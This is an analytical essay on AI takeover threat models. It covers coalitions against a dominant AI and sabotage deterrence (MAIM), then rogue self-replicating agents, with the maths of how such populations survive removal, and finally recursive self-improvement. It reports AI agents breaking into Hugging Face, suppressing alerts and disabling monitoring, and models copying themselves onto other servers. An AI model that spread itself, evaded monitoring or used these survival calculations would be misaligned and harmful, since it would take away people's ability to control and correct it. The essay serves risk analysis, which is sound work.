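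Formal institutions are a limited check on a dictator. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, councils and parliaments can make a dictatorship more stable by regulating how its leaders share power, but only if the dictator's allies could credibly rebel. A council that can observe each of his steps will not stop him if it has no means to act against him.

### Who would balance against an AI system

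An AI takeover would take power from nearly everyone, so nearly everyone would have a reason to resist it. Humans run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI systems need. Other AI systems might also resist if their goals differed from the winning system's. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, an essay on whether one AI could end up controlling everything, suggests that agents could agree to punish anyone who seizes resources by force. An agent would then benefit from seizing resources only if it took enough to hold off all the others before they reacted. Agents with foresight might also devote substantial resources to stopping a rival long before it was close to winning.

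But some of what makes conquest unattractive among humans might not apply to AI systems. Hoffman points out that a defeated person's skills are often worth more than their property, and that a conqueror destroys much of this value by enslaving them. An AI system that seizes a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, and so absorb its resources without having to govern anyone. Hoffman also describes how AI systems might negotiate a surrender. If the weaker one holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger one could rewrite its own goals to devote up to that share to what the weaker one values. An AI system that could verify such a change would have less reason to fear joining the stronger side than Bavaria's king, who had to guess whether Napoleon would keep his promises. This assumes that AI systems have well-defined goals they can rewrite and inspect, and it is not clear that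 real ones will.

Humans might also side with an AI system, or at least leave it alone, because it is useful to them. A company that shuts down a suspicious system loses revenue to competitors that keep theirs running, which is another example of the free-rider problem. Shutting the system down also becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it. In Svolik's terms, the threat to remove the system could become less credible even if the system did nothing to defend itself.

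The visibility of the threat probably matters most. Austria and Prussia knew what Napoleon had taken from them but still took years to act together. An AI system that took power through small thefts, contracts and favours might give its opponents no comparable moment to unite.

### Lawsuits and declarations after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reactions give some idea of how quickly governments and companies notice such behaviour and whether they act together. The break-in was not an attempt to take over the world, so there was no reason to expect a response on the scale of 1813.

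California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. He is seeking court orders to change the company's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). He relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a doctrine that protects rights shared by a whole community. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI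 lab has identified.

The suit hurts OpenAI and may make other developers more careful. But the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced it, and a court will take longer still to issue final orders. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, outsiders did not know about roughly two-thirds of them. Dictators in Svolik's model benefit from the same kind of ignorance, because nobody can punish a step they haven't seen. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so even the developer may not see every step.

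A broader response came on 9 November, a week before the lawsuit, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could make late recognition less likely, if the signatories send them. But a coalition without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would have trouble stopping a dangerous system that either country, or a company based in one of them, wanted to keep running.

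The lawsuit and the Paris Call are therefore modest evidence that humans will respond to a visible incident, and rather better evidence that the response will be slow and incomplete. A far more harmful attack might provoke a faster response, as Napoleon's return did in 1815, though his opponents had fought him as a coalition until the previous April and were already meeting in Vienna.

### Deterrence by sabotage

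*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a form of balancing that doesn't need a coalition. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would frighten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it succeeded or harm everyone if it lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finished. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

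Knowing this, no state should expect a bid for sole control of superintelligence to succeed. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think the great powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what they are doing.

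The proposal deals well with free riding, because a state that fears for its survival has reason to act even if nobody helps, and a cyberattack needs no alliance. The proposal also calls for a response before the leading project becomes too strong to challenge.

Recognising a decisive advance in AI is a much greater difficulty, an objection Jason Ross Arnold (2025) made in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A nuclear power can see that missiles are coming, but a decisive advance in AI might be a better algorithm that runs in an ordinary data centre. A rival might miss it, or might attack a harmless project by mistake. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI advance has to strike first, based on a forecast.

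Others doubt that the threat is credible or that the effects of sabotage would last. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. A cyberattack is less dangerous, but the target can repair the damage, spread its computers over more sites and keep what its researchers have learned. Defenders of the proposal can answer that even a moderate chance of losing an expensive training run might persuade a government to negotiate. That seems plausible for a state with much to lose and a rival it can talk to.

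Sabotage by rival states is a less plausible check on an AI system acting on its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to stop governments from racing, which would also reduce the risk that a government builds a system it can't control. But if an AI system had already spread through companies in several countries, there would be no single project to attack, and some of the computers it was using might belong to the states meant to sabotage it.

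## AI agents that earn money and copy themselves

An AI system could spread beyond the reach of sabotage through what researchers call rogue replication, in which AI agents that no human controls earn money, obtain computing power and run more copies of themselves. This is the simplest form of compounding, because each success adds another agent that can try to do the same.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the threat of AI agents that earn money and copy themselves in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It found no decisive barrier to such agents, although its writers disagreed about whether they would reach a dangerous scale. Since then, AI companies have given the threat less weight in their rules. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, recount that Anthropic once listed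 replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release. Over the same period, AI models' measured ability to copy themselves rose quickly.

### The money loop

An agent in this loop might sell programming work, trade, or defraud people. It uses the money to rent servers and start a copy there, which then does the same. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, treats them as a near-term possibility. It points to people who already use agents such as OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. But those agents work for their owners, and people's willingness to try this doesn't show that the agents earn more than they cost.

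The population's growth rate depends on how much each copy earns beyond its running costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that running a copy costs $2,000 a month and starting a new one costs another $2,000. If each copy earns $3,000 a month, two copies save enough in a month to start a third, and the population grows by 50% a month. If each earns $2,200, it grows by 10%. In both cases growth is exponential even though earnings per copy stay constant, as with a savings account at a fixed interest rate. If each earns less than $2,000, the agents can't pay for the copies they already have. If defenders shut down a tenth of the copies every month, the population that earns $2,200 per copy stops growing.

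### What agents can already do

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 20 families of tasks to test four abilities an agent needs to replicate. The agent has to obtain a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a copy needs to run), install copies on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access without humans taking it back. In the first round, in 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families.

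Models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple version of the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, although AISI expected better image generators to help models pass them soon. Success within ten tries is a generous standard for a rogue agent, since a failed fraud or break-in can expose it.

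On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025. But AISI found that models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to them. This is a serious weakness for compounding, because an agent can't rely on copies that soon disappear to help with later steps.

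In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that loss of control would require abilities that current systems could not combine in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. That judgement looks dated after the break-in at Hugging Face five months later, in which hundreds of agents worked together for more than two days, although they were not trying to support themselves. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence on replication as conflicting. It relied on two 2025 studies, RepliBench and one other, neither of which showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles.

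An agent would also have to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues mention earlier work in which more than half of the tested models tried to do so when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that an agent runs. A model might copy itself in such a test without caring about its own survival, because more copies may help it do its job. It would also take only one person to release a self-copying agent on purpose.

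### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, install a complete working copy of an AI model there, and have that copy attack another server. Their main model was a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. It installed a working copy on the first server in 19% of attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. Copies succeeded in 9% of attacks on a second server and 6% of attacks on a third.

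Multiplying these success rates gives about a one in a thousand chance that three single attempts in a row succeed. Each server had a different security flaw and the copies mostly kept their abilities, so the fall from 19% to 6% does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, a smaller Qwen model made its way across three servers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction at the start. The researchers then stopped it.

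Anthropic's Claude models improved even faster at the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude agents were installing Qwen, however, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. Qwen is a weaker model, so the agents Claude created in this experiment would not match its 81% success rate.

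Each target was easy, with a single flaw and no further defences. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, calling such a system "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Ordinary worms rely on tricks their makers wrote in advance, so a planner that can adapt to an unfamiliar machine is a substantial addition.

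In work for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they got one of Google's small models to run, slowly, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. They also released a worm in a simulated network of eight machines. With GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect the smaller models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

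When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, or from odds of about 0.8 to more than 5. Differences in strength between systems can't easily explain this rise, since the later copies were the same model. The notes matter for compounding because they are an advantage that takes almost no resources to keep and that each copy can pass on.

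Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a forecast of an outbreak. They matter less for judging the notes, because the first generation had the same help from the researchers and the later copies still did better.

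None of these experiments tested the full loop, in which an agent earns money, rents computers with it and copies itself onto them. The agents took over other people's computers instead, which avoids rent but gives every owner a reason to remove the agents.

### How many footholds are enough

A copy that succeeds in only 6% of its attempts to copy itself might still keep a population going. If it makes 20 attempts before someone removes it, it leaves 1.2 new copies on average. The newsletter Import AI (2026) made a similar point about another worm agent, which completed a full attack only about 37% of the time but was resilient as a whole. Whether a population survives depends on how many new copies each copy leaves and how much luck the first few need.

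Mathematicians study such populations as branching processes. Suppose that in each period defenders remove a foothold with probability 0.4, and that otherwise it becomes two. Every foothold faces these odds independently of the others. Let q be the probability that a line started by one foothold eventually dies out. Either defenders remove the first foothold at once, or it becomes two and both of their lines die out later. So:

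q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct because the chance that the line has died out rises towards 2/3 with each period but never passes it. That chance is 40% after the first period, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 49.6% after the second, and about 55% after the third. Each later figure comes from putting the previous one into the right-hand side of the equation.

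Ten independent lines all die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. For twenty lines, the probability is about 0.03%. More generally, if doubling has probability b and removal has a smaller probability d, a single line dies out with probability d/b. If removal is at least as likely as doubling, every line dies out eventually, however many there are at the start.

In this model, early gains make a line much more likely to last, although the odds for any single foothold never improve. A line that survives its first period has two footholds, and its chance of lasting forever rises from 33% to 56%. With four footholds, the chance is 80%. Once a population reaches a few dozen, removing footholds one at a time is very unlikely to wipe it out, so the same defensive effort achieves much more if it comes early.

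Defenders can also try to raise the loss rate, the share of footholds they remove in each period. For a population that starts with ten footholds, raising the rate from 40% to 45% would increase the chance of eventual extinction from 2% to 13%. Raising it to 50% would make extinction certain, but it might take a long time. At exactly 50%, the population still has about a 27% chance of surviving after 60 periods.

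### One event that removes every copy

The calculation assumes that defenders find each foothold separately. That assumption is unsafe because copies of one AI model have so much in common. They may all rely on the same security flaw, which a software company can patch, or keep their money with the same exchange, which can freeze it. A method that detects one copy will probably detect the rest.

Suppose that each period has a 5% chance of such a common-cause loss, which destroys the whole population. The chance of surviving 60 periods is then at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, whether the population has a hundred copies or a hundred million. The average population size can still be high despite this risk. With the earlier odds of doubling and removal plus the 5% risk, a population started by one foothold has an average of about 2,600 footholds after 60 periods, even though more than 95% of such populations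 have none by then. The average is high because a few populations become enormous.

A population of agents can avoid eventually losing everything only if the risk of a total loss falls as the population grows. If the 5% risk per period halved after every ten periods, the chance of never suffering a total loss would be about 36%. Spreading across different countries, types of machine, sources of income and AI models might reduce the risk. Each of these makes the agents' work harder, since a method that succeeds in one setting may fail in another.

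The choice of model also affects how easily many agents can be stopped at once. *personality self replicators*, an essay on agents like OpenClaw, points out that such an agent consists of a few text files and some free software, and uses a model that runs elsewhere, so it only has to copy the text files to copy itself. Such agents can use the best commercial models, but someone has to pay for access, and a model's developer may be able to cut off many of them together. An agent that runs on its own downloaded weights needs no such access, and Zhou and Freeman stress that there would be no central point at which to switch it off.

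### Growing faster than everyone else

A rogue population of AI agents can grow for years and still become less important, because the rest of the world is also adding agents. Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026), which means doubling about every five and a half months. A rogue population has to double faster than that to increase its share.

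| Time the rogue population takes to double | Its share of total capacity after one year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | about 890 times larger |
| 3 months | 3.5 times larger |
| 4 months | 1.7 times larger |
| 6 months | 13% smaller |
| 12 months | 57% smaller |

The hypothetical agents that earned $2,200 a month and grew by 10% a month would take a little over seven months to double, even if none were removed, so they would fall behind. They would need to earn about $2,270 a month to keep up.

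The threshold may change. Li estimates that raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, which would mean doubling about every nine months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found similar growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The rest of Li's increase comes largely from newer chips that run agents more efficiently. A population of agents confined to old or stolen machines would miss that improvement and need more machines to compensate.

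The total number of AI agents is already very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If a rogue population starts with 1,000 copies when the world has 100 million agents, and doubles every month, it reaches 1% of the total in about a year. If it doubles every four months, its share still rises throughout, but it needs more than twelve years to reach 1% because the total is growing too.

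Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double within days, which is far above the threshold. If it doubled every four days, it would spread from one device to a million in 80 days. But if a copy needs 15 television boxes, as in their test, a million boxes would run only about 67,000 slow copies of a small model. Growth at that speed would also soon use up the poorly secured devices.

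A rogue population's share of total capacity is the right measure for a takeover only if the other agents hinder it. Most of them will be writing software or answering customers, not searching for rogue copies. The rogue population could therefore outgrow the world's security capacity while its share of the total shrinks. The harm to fraud victims also depends on how many agents are defrauding people, not on their share of the total.

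### Markets, prices and attention

Money is likely to limit growth before hardware does. In the example of monthly doubling, the population reaches about 4 million copies after a year. At $2,000 a month each, they would cost nearly $100 billion a year to run. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, which would pay for about 700,000 copies for a year. Of this, $2.8 billion came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. A tenth of that $2.8 billion would pay for roughly 12,000 copies.

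These figures leave out crime that nobody reported to the FBI, and honest work is a much larger market than crime. But agents that depend on fraud would face diminishing returns, because existing criminals also use AI, victims become more careful, and banks delay suspicious payments.

The cost of running a copy won't stay at $2,000 either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. The same stolen money would then pay for more copies. But everyone else's agents would get cheaper too, which would lower the price of any honest work that rogue agents sell. However, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage could keep the rent for computing hardware high and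 force rogue agents to bid against companies that can pay more.

A larger population also attracts more attention. Local police would handle a dozen fraudulent agents, but a hundred thousand would be a priority for governments and large technology companies. Suppose the loss rate starts at 40% and rises by one percentage point for every thousand copies. Growth then stops at about 10,000 copies, where a copy is as likely to be removed as to double. The population might stay near that size for a long time, as a costly nuisance that never becomes strong enough to do more. To grow further, it would need to stay hidden or make itself hard to remove.

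Hardware is in some respects easier to monitor than money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If those two governments required data centres to check who rents large numbers of chips, they could keep rogue agents away from most of the best hardware. The agents could still use gaming computers, household devices and any servers they could obtain by theft or through front companies.

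The copies may also hinder each other, because they would compete for the same customers, victims and unprotected machines. Evolution could make this worse. *personality self replicators* warns that the threat could escalate quickly once variants that spread better begin to outnumber the others. Because this selection favours only copying, a variant that saved its money for a distant plan to gain control would lose ground to one that spent everything on new copies. A large population could therefore be very hard to eradicate even if it had no plan to gain control. Identical copies of one model might cooperate more easily than human criminals do, particularly if they shared a goal from the start, but they would have to keep that goal while they adapted to different surroundings.

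### Relying on open models

Agents that carry their own weights will usually have to use open models, which anyone can download, unless they can steal better ones from inside an AI company. In 2025 AISI cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model was about three months behind on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability, which would matter more to rogue agents than general performance.

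Six months is a long time at the present rate of progress, as Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in nine months suggests. Defenders with the best closed models would face weaker and probably far fewer opponents. Rogue agents could switch to each new open model as it came out, but they would still be months behind. To catch up, they would themselves have to improve the models, which takes far more computing power than running them.

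But the agents attack ordinary computers, not the best closed models, and many of those computers run software that is itself months out of date. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Defenders had already found and fixed those flaws, but their lead didn't protect users until the fixes were installed.

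## AI that improves AI research: when progress speeds itself up

AI companies, unlike rogue agents, have enough computing power to improve their models, and they already use AI for much of their research. Better AI can do more of this research, which produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

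Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also applies the term to cases where AI merely multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains soon taper off. Which of these happens depends largely on whether better AI adds research capacity faster than research gets harder.

AI could greatly expand research capacity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a day of research takes an AI model about 500,000 tokens. If AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

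### Doublings that speed up or slow down

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for Forethought, models what would happen once AI systems did all of the research. The model holds hardware fixed because chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use better software immediately.

In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, they need three months to write them. Four researchers then need 4.5 months to write the 18 papers for the halving after that. Progress slows because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed triples. If the number of papers needed grows by only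 half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the three halvings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

Outside the toy example, Eth and Davidson use a quantity called r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort since the field began. A gain in capability also counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

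One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of total effort, so the effort needed for each software doubling is 2^(1/r) times the effort needed for the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, and software grows like savings at a fixed interest rate. Above 1, the interest rate itself keeps rising. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson chose for illustration.

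| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 43 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings of software efficiency take about ten months and make it 32 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of current progress from software and hardware combined.

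At r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about nine months. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. A constant r already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, since at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 78% more work than the last. But the difficulty may rise faster than a constant r implies as researchers use up the easier improvements. A fixed set of computers must also have some limit to what it can do, and r is zero at that limit because further work achieves nothing.

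Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson think it is probably well beyond human-level AI. They note that companies train the largest models with roughly a hundred times as many operations as a human brain performs by age thirty, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

How quickly r falls matters as much as where it starts. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.02 with each doubling. It reaches 1 after ten doublings, which take about seven months. Progress is then only about twice as fast as at the start and slows from there, but software has already improved a thousandfold.

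### What the data say about r

For image recognition, Epoch AI compared improvements in software with the number of people publishing in the field, and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then made two adjustments, both based largely on judgment. They first raised the figures to a range of about 1 to 4, to allow for gains in capability and for improvements made after training. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware grew during the period Epoch's data covers but would not grow in their scenario.

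As the table shows, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at one end of that range and a little over three months at the other. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people don't step in to prevent it.

Newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so only the last excludes values below 1, which would mean a slowdown. The data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and this growth may have enabled some of the improvements attributed to researchers. On the other hand, the estimates leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training.

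Using the average of these central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

The 17-month figure relies on estimates in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is a generous assumption, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed of progress, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. That would still be very fast, but it assumes that r stays constant and nothing else holds the research back.

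### Can researchers replace computing power?

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and computing power start with equal weight, and a company then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments. Effective research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and only about twofold if it is 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of added researchers could more than double the original effort.

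In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with another. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

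The two versions give different results because they count different things. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can replace people. The second counts experiments near the scale of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that they had no good substitute for large experiments.

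I don't think either figure can settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company and year, so the data can't show whether companies run fewer of them when they become expensive. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

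One of Eth and Davidson's replies to the objection is that more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that it also reduces the compute needed for training, in the same proportion. So a company that uses the compute it saves to train a stronger model, and needs experiments on the same scale, can't run more experiments than before.

Their more convincing reply is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work more on the tools around a finished model, which need little computing power. These savings would help, but to remove the bottleneck for good, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments,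 because a single improvement raises the number of useful experiments only once.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But gains used to shorten runs can't also go towards stronger models, so progress would accelerate less.

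Until AI can do all of the research, the tasks left to people may also slow it down, as Tom Cunningham and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This bottleneck can ease before full automation. If AI did 95% of the tasks, people could give the other 5% about 20 times as much attention.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The leading companies are at this stage of partial automation, and most of the data come from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

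In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much as they could without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that figure, and there is good reason to distrust such answers. In a trial by METR in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge its effect.

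Thomas Kwa of METR instead estimated the effect from the amount of code (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than necessary and researchers may use it for tasks that weren't worth doing by hand.

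The company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers' work does, because it also depends on computing power. In a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula assumes an elasticity of 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The result is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. Doubling that pace would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive according to the same formula, or about five times as productive according to Redwood Research's guess.

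These figures are several months old, and automation has continued. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In November, OpenAI published new measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports as the main result that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. Staff probably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so agents likely complete a smaller share of all research tasks.

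AI does best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to work on remains harder for AI. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, then asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Selecting those moments favours the models over the researchers, but the improvement between models is still informative.

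AI progress accelerates by itself when each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without more people or computers. A company that works 1.7 times as fast has not yet reached that point. Chan and colleagues think the gains are not there yet but are probably getting close. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it does not yet know how to automate AI research completely and safely.

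### Defenders get better AI too

Greater capability could help with nearly all the later steps of a takeover, whereas stolen money may help with only one or two. An AI system that is better at research may also be better at hacking, persuasion, planning and making money. In the earlier example of six steps with even odds, raising the odds of success at every step to 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) would raise the chance of a takeover from 1.6% to 26%.

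But if defenders' AI improved equally, the odds could stay at 1 and the chance at 1.6%. So for most steps, an attacker's lead over its opponents matters more than its absolute ability. Steps where defence depends on slow physical work can be exceptions. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI speeding up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient.

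*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even gradual progress in AI could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Many people had expected gradual progress to prevent this, because rivals would always be only slightly behind and could join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. Leads of that length are common, and he thought a leading project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years.

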